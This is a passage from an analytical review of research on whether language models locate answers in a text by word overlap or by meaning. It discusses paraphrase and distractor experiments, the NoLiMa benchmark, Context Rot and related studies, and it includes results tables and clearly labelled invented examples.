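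The 2022 experiments by Shinoda and colleagues also suggest that questions for which word matching fails are harder in themselves. They varied the share of these questions in the training data from none to all. At almost every share, BERT still did better on the questions for which word matching worked. A model has little reason to learn a cue that usually fails in training, so at least part of the remaining gap probably comes from the difficulty of the questions. Shinoda and colleagues conclude instead that balancing the training data isn't enough to prevent this kind of shortcut.

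Changing the training data can nevertheless reduce the gap. Shinoda and colleagues (2021) replaced words in the training questions with synonyms, such as "heterodoxy" for "heresy". On one of their two test sets, this raised the smaller BERT model's score on low-overlap questions from 70.9% to 73.6%, slightly above its score on high-overlap questions. Training could therefore fix whatever had made the low-overlap questions in that set harder for the model. But the model may have improved because it relied less on shared words or because it learned more synonyms, and the scores don't distinguish these explanations.

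To supply missing knowledge, Kwon and colleagues added relevant facts from a commonsense database to the question or the passage, without changing the model. Scores on previously failed questions rose significantly. A lack of knowledge could explain this improvement, but so could greater word overlap between the question and the passage. For example, adding the fact that a bike is a bicycle may put the passage's own word into the question.

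Overlap can also be present without affecting the answer. In one SQuAD example, the question is when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system. The answer sentence shares several words with the question, but it also contains the passage's only date. Sugawara and colleagues found that BiDAF still answered "November 2014" when they gave it only the question's first word, "When". On QAngaroo, BiDAF scored nearly as well with only the first token of each question (47.5) as with the full question (49.3).

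Schlegel and colleagues' simple program likewise shows only that a model could find some answers through overlap and position, not that neural models do. A neural model reached an F1 score of 66% in finding HotpotQA's supporting sentences, compared with 26% for the program, but the neural model had far more training examples. To establish what a model uses, researchers need to change the overlap while keeping the answer the same, for instance by rewording the question or adding adversarial sentences to the passage.

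### Differences from prompted models

The fine-tuned models learned from thousands of examples in which shared words often led to the answer, and researchers usually tested them on questions from the same dataset. People usually give a current language model only instructions and a text. It may have seen similar questions in training, but it has not necessarily learned the patterns peculiar to one dataset.

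The older models also work differently. To answer a SQuAD question, BERT marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage instead of writing it word by word. It reads in both directions, so in "Tim loves tea" the position of "Tim" can hold information about "tea". BERT therefore avoids the difficulty that forward copying has with "Who loves tea?"

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, also differs in size, with 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest model in the table. A model that large would show almost no gap if the trend in the table continued, but the trend comes from only three versions of one model and short texts. SQuAD passages average about 150 tokens, so even a weak match competes with far fewer alternatives than it would in a long prompt.

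## Paraphrased questions and synonym swaps

Rewording a question or an answer sentence can remove shared words without changing the meaning. If the model relies on word overlap, its accuracy should fall as the shared words disappear, but if it relies on meaning, its answer should stay the same.

Rewording the question changes its overlap with every sentence in the text. Rewording the answer sentence leaves the question's overlap with the other sentences as it was, though the new wording may fit the surrounding text less well. Swapping a single content word leaves the fewest other explanations for a wrong answer, but it may also leave most of the overlap in place. With the text "Maria repaired the bicycle. Omar sold the bike.", two possible swaps in the question give these values:

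| Question | Overlap with Maria's sentence | Overlap with Omar's sentence | Sentence with the most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who repaired the bicycle? | 3/4 | 1/4 | Maria's |
| Who fixed the bicycle? | 2/4 | 1/4 | Maria's |
| Who repaired the bike? | 2/4 | 2/4 | Tie |
| Who fixed the bike? | 1/4 | 2/4 | Omar's |

Replacing "repaired" removes a third of the shared words, but a model that strictly followed overlap would still answer "Maria". Only a paraphrase that changes which sentence shares the most words with the question can refute the strict version of the overlap account. The weaker version also predicts some loss of accuracy when a paraphrase reduces the overlap without changing which sentence has the most.

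### Gan and Ng's paraphrased SQuAD questions

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, made two sets of reworded SQuAD questions. For the neutral set, they trained a network to rewrite a question around a suggested word or phrase from a paraphrase database. One rewrite changed "incompatible with" to "inconsistent with". Two people rated each of 3,000 rewrites, and Gan and Ng kept only those both raters considered equivalent to the original. Limiting the set to one rewrite per question left 1,062.

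The other set has only 56 questions, which Gan and Ng wrote by hand using words that appear near a wrong candidate answer of the right type. One passage contains the statement "826 Doctor Who instalments have been televised since 1963" and later describes the series being filmed for HDTV starting with a 2009 special. The original question was "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", and the model answered 2009. Gan and Ng changed it to "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", and the model answered 1963. In the excerpt they quote, the sentences about 1963 and 2009 each share two words with the original question. The new question shares five words with the sentence about 1963 and still only two with the sentence about 2009.

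They tested BERT, BiDAF and DrQA, another early neural model. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Neutral set: original | Neutral set: reworded | Borrowed-word set: original | Borrowed-word set: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 63.2 |
| DrQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 73.5 | 81.6 | 38.3 |

The models lost 2 to 3 points on the neutral set and 26 to 43 points on the borrowed-word set. On the 56 questions in the borrowed-word set, BERT's exact answers fell from 46 to 32, DrQA's from 40 to 22 and BiDAF's from 42 to 17. Drops this large are unlikely to be chance, even with so few questions.

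The neutral set provides little evidence about fact selection. Gan and Ng print two of its failures, and in both, the right and wrong answers are in the same sentence. For example, when they replaced "happening to" with "going on with" in a question about subscriber numbers, the answer changed from "flattened" to "growth", although the text reads "the growth in subscriber numbers elsewhere in Europe flattened". The model found the right sentence but took the wrong word from it. That sentence did not contain "happening", so the paraphrase did not remove a shared word.

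The borrowed-word set is much closer to a direct test of the overlap account because it adds shared words to a sentence that doesn't answer the question. The result supports the weaker version of the account for these models. BERT still answered 57% of the questions correctly, whereas a model that strictly followed overlap would have scored close to zero if the borrowed words always gave the wrong sentence the most overlap.

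Words borrowed from the passage also add their meaning to the question. "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised" is a good paraphrase of what the passage reports about 1963, and only "in HDTV" makes that answer wrong. A hurried reader or a model that compared meanings loosely could make the same mistake. Gan and Ng report human ratings only for the neutral set, and they don't report how often a wrong answer was the candidate whose neighbouring words they had borrowed.

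Part of the weakness came from the training data. Gan and Ng retrained the models with 25,000 extra questions that their network had reworded using phrases from sentences containing other candidate answers. BERT recovered about 41% of its loss on the borrowed-word set, BiDAF about 21%, and DrQA only 3%. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) later reported improving on BERT by 4.2 points on the borrowed-word set and 1.0 on the neutral set.

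### Reworded questions and documents for prompted models

Few published experiments with prompted models reword a question while keeping the context the same, and those that do seldom measure lexical overlap. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, studied systems that search a document collection and put the results into a model's prompt. In one condition they skipped the search and gave the model only correct documents, so any change in accuracy had to come from how the model handled the question. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on general and biomedical questions. They made five new versions of every question for each kind of change.

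Making the tone more formal was the change closest to a pure paraphrase. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote "when does the cannes film festival take place" as "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" The formal versions raised accuracy for some combinations of model and dataset and lowered it for others. Deliberately ambiguous wording lowered accuracy across the datasets, but this would be expected whether a model matches words or meanings, because a vaguer question gives it less information to match.

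Perçin and colleagues also ran the same questions through search programs. One was BM25, the word-matching score that search engines use, which shows how the paraphrases affect a system that relies on matching words. Another was BGE, a neural search model that compares vectors representing whole texts. The table gives the percentage of relevant documents that each program returned among its first five results.

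| Dataset | BM25: original | BM25: formal | BGE: original | BGE: formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.8 | 54.2 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Natural Questions | 35.9 | 32.8 | 64.6 | 61.7 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 45.2 | 37.9 | 36.1 | 34.8 |

With the formal wording, BM25 lost 9% to 16% of its original score and BGE lost 3% to 5%. A version of BM25 that also searched titles lost 3% to 12%. The paraphrases therefore removed words that a word-matching program uses, yet the prompted models showed no consistent loss. This is some evidence against the overlap account, but the comparison is uneven because BM25 had to find a document among millions, whereas the language models were given only correct documents, with few competing sentences.

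Typing errors also break a literal match without changing what the user meant. Errors in a tenth of the words reduced BM25's score on Natural Questions from 35.9% to 25.9%. With these errors, the language models lost a lot of accuracy when they had to answer from memory, but they recovered most of it when the prompt contained the correct documents. Most words in each question were still intact, though, so a model could have matched those.

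Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, tested nine models on 6,000 questions about company reports, economic surveys and housing policy, changing both questions and documents. When they altered the question, they kept the correct documents in the prompt. Average accuracy across all the altered versions ranged from 55% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 65% (GPT-4.1). Changes to individual words reduced performance significantly more than changes to grammar or single characters, or added irrelevant information. The overlap account predicts this pattern, since a new grammatical form can keep most of the original words. But the word-level changes included synonyms and typing errors, and the published scores don't separate them.

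Zeng and colleagues also reworded the documents but not the question. They had a language model translate the text into another language and back, which changes much of the wording and is meant to preserve the facts. Performance fell significantly, as the overlap account predicts. This is the closest these experiments come to rewording the answer sentence for a prompted model, but it is weak evidence because translating a financial report twice may also blur a technical term or lose a qualification that the question depends on. All nine models scored lower overall on changed documents than on changed questions, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the score for changed documents also covers documents from which Zeng and colleagues had removed the answer and documents that a search program had chosen.

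Paraphrasing a question can lower a model's score even when there is no passage to read. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reworded ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions without passages, and two 7-billion-parameter models lost between 6 and 10 percentage points. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models scored lower on paraphrased questions across six benchmarks, and *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models were usually more consistent, though not fully consistent. A model may have seen the original wording of a public test in training, or it may handle common phrasings better. An experiment on fact selection therefore needs to show a larger loss than the same rewording causes without a passage.

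### Question similarity in Context Rot

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) varied the answer sentence instead of the question and measured the effect at different text lengths. It covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not every experiment used all of them. Chroma used two kinds of background text, Paul Graham's essays and research papers, and wrote one question for each kind. The question for the essays was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" For each question, Chroma wrote eight answer sentences, some closer to the question's wording and meaning than others.

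Chroma scored the resemblance between each question and answer sentence with embedding models, which turn texts with related content into similar vectors. The score was the cosine between the two vectors, averaged over five models. Scores ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the writing question and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the other. Chroma then placed each answer sentence at 11 positions in texts of eight lengths, which made 88 prompts per sentence for each background text. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, after adjustments that brought its agreement with human grades above 99% on a sample of about 500.

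In short texts, the models, especially the stronger ones, did well even when the answer sentence was least similar to the question. As the text grew longer, accuracy fell faster for less similar sentences. The position of the answer sentence made no notable difference, so a preference for recent text doesn't explain the result. Chroma presents the accuracies only in charts.

This pattern resembles the earlier calculation with invented attention scores, in which a looser match did well among 1,000 tokens and badly among 32,000. But the experiment can't show whether the loss came from fewer shared words or a weaker connection in meaning, because embedding similarity reflects both. For example, the answer sentence with the second-highest similarity to the writing question refers to "the best writing tip I received from my college classmate". It shares nine of the question's twelve words and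 means almost the same thing. To separate the effects of wording and meaning, Chroma would have needed answer sentences with equal similarity scores but different word overlap.

Chroma argues that the difficulty of the question and answer sentence can't explain the decline, since both stayed the same while only the irrelevant text grew. This does show that the models could sometimes connect the two. But a vague answer sentence may be the obvious choice in a short text and only one of many plausible candidates in a long one. Chroma chose sentences that fitted the main topics of the background text, which would make competing candidates more likely.

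One result suggests that competition from the surrounding text matters. When Chroma put answer sentences about search technology into Paul Graham's essays, the strongest models did well throughout, with little difference between more and less similar sentences. But answer sentences about writing didn't get the same advantage in research papers, and two topics are too few to explain why.

Chroma also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells retrieval software, which finds relevant passages so that a developer doesn't have to put a whole collection into the prompt. Evidence that long prompts are unreliable makes such software more attractive. Chroma published its code, so other researchers can repeat the experiment. In a separate experiment in the report, Chroma added distractors to the text.

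### Controls for meaning and difficulty

A paraphrase can change a question's correct answer without anyone noticing. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that on HotpotQA, 37.0% of answers were exactly correct for the original questions, compared with 27.4% for paraphrases that a model wrote without seeing the correct answer. When the model could see the answer while paraphrasing, the figure was 36.4%. Nearly all of the apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore have come from paraphrases that changed what was being asked. The model may also have made the questions easier by including hints when it could see the answer.

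Having people check the paraphrases avoids relying on the model that wrote them. In Gan and Ng's study, an automatic filter first removed rewrites with low similarity scores, yet only 78.1% of the human ratings accepted a remaining rewrite as equivalent. An experiment without human checks could therefore include many questions whose meaning has changed.

A synonym that works in one sentence can change the meaning of another. "Fixed" can replace "repaired" in a sentence about a bicycle, but "Who fixed the race?" is about cheating. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) treats the choice of a replacement as dependent on the whole sentence, and its survey participants preferred substitutes from a method that took the sentence into account. Raters should therefore see the complete question and the text, not just the pair of words.

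A paraphrase may also keep its meaning but be harder to process because it is longer or uses rarer words. Perçin and colleagues checked this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. GPT-4o's paraphrases had lower perplexity than the original questions, so unnatural wording can't explain the losses they caused. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found that paraphrases that made a small Qwen model fail were similar in length and grammatical complexity to those that didn't. Neither check covers how many tokens a synonym splits into, which could affect literal matching even if the model handles the word well.

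An experimenter can cancel out such differences by using both words in both places. Suppose that the text includes either "Maria repaired the bicycle" or "Maria repaired the bike", along with "Omar repaired the lamp". The question is either "Who repaired the bicycle?" or "Who repaired the bike?" These invented accuracies illustrate the calculation:

| Question | Text has "bicycle" | Text has "bike" |
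|---|---|---|
| Uses "bicycle" | 90% | 82% |
| Uses "bike" | 83% | 95% |

The average is 92.5% when the words match and 82.5% when they don't, so the mismatch lowers it by 10 points. Each word occurs equally often in both averages, so a general difficulty with "bicycle" can't produce the difference. An experimenter who kept "bike" in the text and only changed the question from "bike" to "bicycle" would have measured a loss of 13 points. For the opposite change, with "bicycle" in the text, the loss would have been 7 points.

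When the words don't match, both sentences share only "repaired" and "the" with the question, so a model that relied only on word overlap would choose between Maria and Omar at chance. A model that relied on meaning should be almost as accurate as when the words match, provided that it treats "bike" and "bicycle" as synonyms.

Asking the same question about a very short text can test that knowledge, but the text needs at least two possible answers. If it contained only Maria's sentence, the model could answer "Maria" without understanding the question. If the model reliably chooses Maria over Omar even though the question is worded differently from her sentence, the strict overlap account is wrong for that case. If its accuracy then falls in a longer text, and falls further than it does when the words match, shared words help it find the sentence. But an attention head that matches words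 loosely could produce the same result as one that matches them literally.

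## Questions that share no content words with the answer sentence

A paraphrased question usually keeps some of its original words, which a model may still use to find the answer sentence. Modarressi and colleagues designed NoLiMa so that its questions share nearly no words with their answer sentences. A model should fail these questions even in a short text if the strict overlap account is right, but should do well if the meaning account is right and the model knows the facts that link each question to its answer sentence.

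### The design of NoLiMa

Each test places one answer sentence in a text made from books. In one example, the answer sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. "Which character has been to Dresden?" is a one-hop question, because the model only needs to know that the opera house is in Dresden. "Which character has been to the state of Saxony?" is a two-hop question, because the model must also know that Dresden is in Saxony. Other questions rely on common sense instead of geography. For "Which character cannot eat fish-based meals?", the answer sentence says that Yuki has been vegan for years.

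The benchmark has 58 pairs of questions and answer sentences. Modarressi and colleagues avoided keywords whose spelling hints at the right country and ambiguous ones such as "Cambridge", which is a city in both the United Kingdom and the United States. The person's name varies at random and never occurs in the books.

The researchers built the background text by joining random snippets of fewer than 250 tokens from ten books, so that a model couldn't rely on having memorized a book. They filtered the books in two steps. First, an embedding model identified the words most similar to each question's keyword, and a researcher decided which were similar enough that the sentences containing them should be removed. Second, Llama 3.3 70B read the books in short pieces and flagged anything that might accidentally answer a question, for a researcher to review. When they tested this second step on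 pieces that did contain an answer sentence, the model recognized it 99.8% of the time.

The filtering makes wrong answers easier to interpret, but it also makes the texts easier than many real documents, which often mention a question's keyword in an irrelevant place. (In a separate test, a distractor containing the keyword lowered accuracy further.)

Each answer sentence appears at 26 positions in each of five texts, which gives 58 × 26 × 5 = 7,540 tests per text length. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right name.

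Modarressi and colleagues compare each model with its own base score, which measures its accuracy in short texts. For each of the 58 pairs, they take the model's best average accuracy at 250, 500 or 1,000 tokens, and the base score is the mean of these 58 values. Taking the best of the three lengths slightly inflates the base score. GPT-4o mini, for instance, has a base score of 84.8% but gets only 67.7% at 1,000 tokens, so some of its accuracy is already lost by that length.

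### Accuracy in short and long texts

The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the models. For texts of 128,000 tokens, there were 11 positions instead of 26.

| Model | Base score | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 86.4 | 63.9 | 48.2 | – |
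| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 94.2 | 72.1 | 42.7 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 85.4 | 61.7 | 29.8 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 65.7 | 31.9 | 14.2 | – |
| Command R+ | 90.9 | 77.0 | 39.5 | 7.4 | – |

The high scores in short texts are strong evidence against the strict version of the overlap account. Many sentences in a novel share more words, such as "has" and "been", with the question about Dresden than Yuki's sentence does. A program that chose the sentence with the most shared words would therefore almost always choose the wrong one.

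A model could also do well on short texts by giving the most conspicuous name, since the questions ask for a character and a 250-token snippet may contain only one or two names. This shortcut would work equally well on one-hop and two-hop questions, many of which have the same answer sentence. At 1,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B answered 75.7% of the one-hop questions and 53.4% of the two-hop questions correctly, so its answers depended on what the question asked.

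Accuracy then fell sharply as the texts grew longer. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models in the main comparison scored below half their base score. The exceptions were GPT-4o and, narrowly, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, which Modarressi and colleagues tested later, declined more slowly.

This decline fits the weaker version of the overlap account. It also fits the meaning account if connections in meaning become harder to detect in a long text. The difference between one-hop and two-hop questions shows that overlap can't be the whole explanation, since both kinds share almost no words with their answer sentences:

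| Model | One-hop: base score | One-hop: 32,000 tokens | Two-hop: base score | Two-hop: 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 79.8 | 99.3 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.7 | 56.2 | 96.7 | 25.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 83.3 | 27.5 | 93.6 | 7.9 |

Mistral Large 2 did better on two-hop questions in short texts but much worse in long ones. So even when a model answers a question well in a short text, the question's connection to its answer sentence can be too weak for the model to find that sentence among thousands of others.

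Llama 3.3 70B improved only a little when it could write up to three sentences of reasoning before answering. At 32,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 60.6% on one-hop questions and from 25.9% to 34.3% on two-hop questions. Modarressi and colleagues note that a question with a single clue can't be divided into simpler steps. Reasoning could in principle restore the missing overlap, because a model that wrote "Semper Opera House" while reasoning about Dresden could then match those words in the context. But Dresden has many landmarks, and the model would have to name the right one.

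NoLiMa also tested models trained to reason at length, using the ten pairs that were hardest for the other models. OpenAI's o1 fell from a base score of 99.9% to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens, o3-mini from 98.8% to 18.9%, and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs from 99.9% to 20.7%. On the same pairs at 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 8.9% without reasoning and 10.1% with it. Its errors helped determine which pairs counted as hardest, so the comparison probably exaggerates the reasoning models' advantage somewhat.

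All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their scores are not a guide to what the latest models can do.

### Putting shared words back

To test whether missing overlap causes the decline, Modarressi and colleagues changed the questions in two ways. In one version, the question named the landmark itself, as in "Which character lives next to the Semper Opera House?" In the other, they kept the original question but added four names to choose from, the correct one and three from the surrounding text. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B in percent.

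| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the landmark | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| One-hop | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| One-hop with four names | 98.7 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| Two-hop | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Two-hop with four names | 96.3 | 94.6 | 87.2 |

Modarressi and colleagues conclude that literal matches make the task much simpler. But both changes do more than add shared words. A question that names the opera house no longer requires the model to know where it is, so the rise from 56.2% to 98.5% reflects both the shared words and the removal of a step of inference.

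When the model is given four names to choose from, it still has to make the inference, but there are far fewer possible answers. Lucky guesses explain only part of the improvement. If the model had guessed among the four names whenever it would otherwise have been wrong, its accuracy at 32,000 tokens would have risen to about 67% on one-hop questions and 44% on two-hop questions. It actually scored 93.1% and 87.2%.

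Shared words alone can't explain these scores either. All four names occur in the text, so matching them leads the model to at least four places without showing which is right. To choose Yuki, the model still has to connect Dresden with the opera house. The result suggests that Llama 3.3 70B could make this connection in a 32,000-token text once it had only a few places to check, and that its main difficulty with the original questions was finding the sentence. However, a fairly vague association might have been enough, because the filtering had removed any passage that linked the other three characters to Dresden.

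A cleaner test would add a shared word without changing what the model has to infer. For example, the answer sentence could be "Yuki, a doctor, lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question either "Which doctor has been to Dresden?" or "Which physician has been to Dresden?" Both questions require the same knowledge of Dresden and exclude the same people, but only the first repeats "doctor". An experimenter would also need to test both questions with "physician" in the answer sentence, as in the earlier design with "bicycle" and "bike".

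### The effect of word order

Half of NoLiMa's sentence templates put the name before the keyword, as in "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House," and half put the name after it, as in "The Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives." If a model copies forward from the keyword, the second order should be easier.

By contrast, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did better when the name came first. Modarressi and colleagues explain this in the same way as the earlier example of "Tim loves tea": the position of "Semper Opera House" can hold information about Yuki only if the name comes first. Otherwise the model must rely on traces of the opera house at the position of "Yuki", which they argue are weaker and harder to detect in a long text.

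Forward copying depends on such traces. In "The Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives", the simple induction circuit would store only "where" at the position of "Yuki", so it would need a head that carries information farther.

The result is evidence against forward copying as the main way these two models answer NoLiMa's questions. It fits a model that stores earlier names at later positions, or stores a pointer to them. But Modarressi and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, and they say their explanation needs further study.

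The sentences also differ in more than order. "Then Yuki mentioned that he has been vegan for years" becomes "There was a vegan guest, named Yuki", and another sentence changes from active to passive. Some of the reordered sentences might simply be harder, and NoLiMa can't rule this out because the answer is always the name and never the keyword. Its questions also share no content words with the answer sentence, so a model might still use forward copying when a question does share them.

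### Whether length alone explains the decline

Accuracy might fall in a long text even if the model finds the right sentence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed the information needed for a mathematics, general knowledge or programming problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and irrelevant text between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information word for word. With 30,000-token prompts, Llama 3.1 8B recited it perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the problems was 24.2% lower than with short prompts.

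Perfect recitation shows that the model can find the information when asked to repeat it, but not that it found the information while solving the problem, because Du and colleagues measured the two separately. Their other experiments strengthen the objection. Accuracy also fell when they replaced the irrelevant text with spaces, when they put the information directly before the question, and when they prevented the model from attending to the filler. In the last case, nothing competed for attention, and only the distance between the information and the question had changed.

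Distance can't explain all of NoLiMa's results. Modarressi and colleagues ran a version in which the answer sentence was always in the last 2,000 tokens, while the text before it grew. On two-hop questions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy hardly depended on where the sentence was in that range, but it fell considerably as the text got longer. They conclude that the additional tokens make it harder for attention to find the sentence, as in the earlier softmax calculation. On one-hop questions, accuracy did drop as the sentence moved further from the end.

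Length also seems to hurt some models much less when the filler contains nothing distracting. When Du and colleagues added 30,000 tokens of spaces to four kinds of problem, GPT-4o's scores fell by 0 to 7 percentage points. On NoLiMa, its score fell by almost 30 points at 32,000 tokens. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the small loss with spaces makes it unlikely that length alone accounts for most of the decline on NoLiMa.

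The evidence for Claude 3.5 is less clear. It lost only 6 points on mathematics problems but 67.6 on multiple-choice questions, where its accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to choose an option.

The best control comes from NoLiMa itself. At 32,000 tokens, with the same texts and answer sentences, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 98.5% of the questions that named the landmark. Length therefore did little harm to this model unless it also had to make an inference and find a sentence that shared no words with the question. Du and colleagues' results do not rule out that the inference itself becomes less reliable in a long text, but the high scores with four names are evidence against this being the main cause, because those questions required the same inference.

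A larger study of newer models also suggests that the effect of length depends on the task. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) analyzed 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, using four models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They measured how much of the text each question requires, how widely the relevant passages are scattered, and how many dependent steps lead to the answer. They did not measure how many words each question shares with those passages, so the study can't test the overlap account directly.

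The comparison by Qin and colleagues bears on the objection from length. Within a task, predicted performance was lower for texts at the 75th percentile of length than for those at the 25th, by 1.1 percentage points when the evidence was close together and 2.0 points when it was scattered. NoLiMa's evidence is a single sentence, so by this measure length should matter relatively little. But the comparison starts at 32,000 tokens, where many of the models tested on NoLiMa had already lost more than half their accuracy. It is also observational, and the questions may differ in ways that Qin and colleagues did not measure.

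### Finding the sentence and using it

A model that answers a NoLiMa question wrongly may have missed Yuki's sentence, or found it but not realized that it answered the question. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) asked models to cite the numbered lines that supported their answers, which can help distinguish these failures. The "retrieval" in the title refers to search systems that select passages for a model, not to how a model finds a sentence in its prompt.

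The tests used only NoLiMa's sentences about a vegan and a person with lactose intolerance, each in two word orders and at four positions, giving 16 cases per length. The one-hop questions asked who can't have fish-based meals or milk, and the two-hop questions asked about brandade, a dish of salted cod, or a cappuccino. (An appendix instead gives "Which character is lactose intolerant?" as a one-hop example, which would repeat words from the answer sentence.) The texts were 10,000 to 1 million characters long, with the longest at roughly 240,000 tokens.

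The table shows how many of the 16 cases each model got right when it only had to answer.

| Model | One-hop: 100,000 characters | One-hop: 1 million | Two-hop: 10,000 | Two-hop: 100,000 | Two-hop: 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| GLM-5.2 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | – | 14 | 13 | – |
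| GPT-4o | 16 | – | 14 | 14 | – |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered every one-hop question correctly at all the lengths tested, so some recent models can evidently find a sentence in a very long text even when it shares no content words with the question. Other models still became less accurate as the text got longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 9 of the 16 one-hop cases right at 700,000 characters, about the longest text that fits in its context window.

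These scores don't show how the same models would do on the full benchmark, because this part of it is easier. GPT-4o answered 14 of 16 two-hop questions correctly at both 100,000 and 200,000 characters, but it scored 57.4% on all of NoLiMa's two-hop questions at 32,000 tokens, which is between those two lengths. The 16 cases come from just two facts, and a single case changes a score by over 6 percentage points. Newer models were already available when the study appeared.

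Banerjee and colleagues also used BM25 to rank the lines of the same texts by word overlap with each question. In the text of 1 million characters, they had to take the top 307 of 5,671 lines to include the answer sentence for every one-hop question. In the shortest text, they needed the top five. A model that selected sentences by word overlap would therefore have missed some of these answers at every length, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash missed none.

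A language model trained to score how relevant each line is to a question ranked the answer sentence first for every one-hop question, regardless of the text's length. This model scores one line at a time, so its attention isn't spread across the other lines. A model can therefore detect the connection in meaning between the question and the answer sentence when it sees that sentence without the rest of the text. For two-hop questions, Banerjee and colleagues needed up to the top 149 lines even with this model.

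The citations show that correct answers usually came from the right sentence and were rarely guesses. At 1 million characters, GPT-5 answered 14 of the 16 two-hop questions correctly when it had to cite its evidence, and it cited the right line for 13 of those. Gemini 3 Flash answered 15 correctly and cited the right line each time.

The evidence on wrong answers, which matter most here, is incomplete. Banerjee and colleagues report how often the answer and the citation were both correct, but for texts with one answer sentence they don't report how often a model cited the right line and still answered incorrectly. Comparing short and long texts partly makes up for this. Gemini 3 Flash missed five of the two-hop questions at 10,000 characters and only three at 1 million, so its errors probably had more to do with the inference about brandade or cappuccino than with finding a sentence in a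 long text. GLM-5.2 missed six in the shortest text and twelve in the longest, which suggests that it had trouble with both.

Asking for citations can also change how well a model answers. At 100,000 characters, it reduced GPT-4o's correct answers to two-hop questions from 14 to 9 but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 13 to 15. A missing citation may therefore reflect difficulty with the format as well as a failure to find the line.

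In another version, Banerjee and colleagues added a sentence that supplied the missing fact, such as "Then Yuki mentioned that Brandade is a fish-based dish made with salted cod." This sentence repeats the question's keyword, whereas the sentence about being vegan does not. If shared words determined which line a model found, it should have cited the added sentence more often:

| Model | Cited the sentence about the person's diet | Cited the added sentence with the keyword |
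|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 80.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |

The first two models fit this prediction well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o show the opposite pattern, but they may have found the added sentence and left it out because they could have learned in training that brandade contains fish. The sentence about the person's diet is harder to leave out because it answers the question. o3-mini failed to cite that sentence in 45% of cases, most likely because the model didn't find it, even though it usually found the line that shared a word with the question.

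## Distractors that share the question's words

The overlap account and the meaning account conflict most directly when a distractor repeats the question's words and also offers a wrong answer. The overlap account then predicts which wrong answer the model will give. A drop in accuracy isn't enough to confirm this, because a second candidate answer might lower accuracy whatever words surround it. An experimenter therefore has to vary the answer sentence's overlap with the question separately from the distractor's.

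### Crossing the two overlaps

Suppose the question is always "Who repaired the bicycle?" Each text has one sentence saying that Maria fixed something and another saying that Omar sold something. Each sentence uses either "bicycle" or "bike", which gives four texts. A sentence with "bicycle" shares two of the question's four words, and a sentence with "bike" shares only "the". The last column contains invented accuracies for an imaginary model.

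| Text | Overlap of the answer sentence | Overlap of the rival sentence | Accuracy of a pure overlap reader | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
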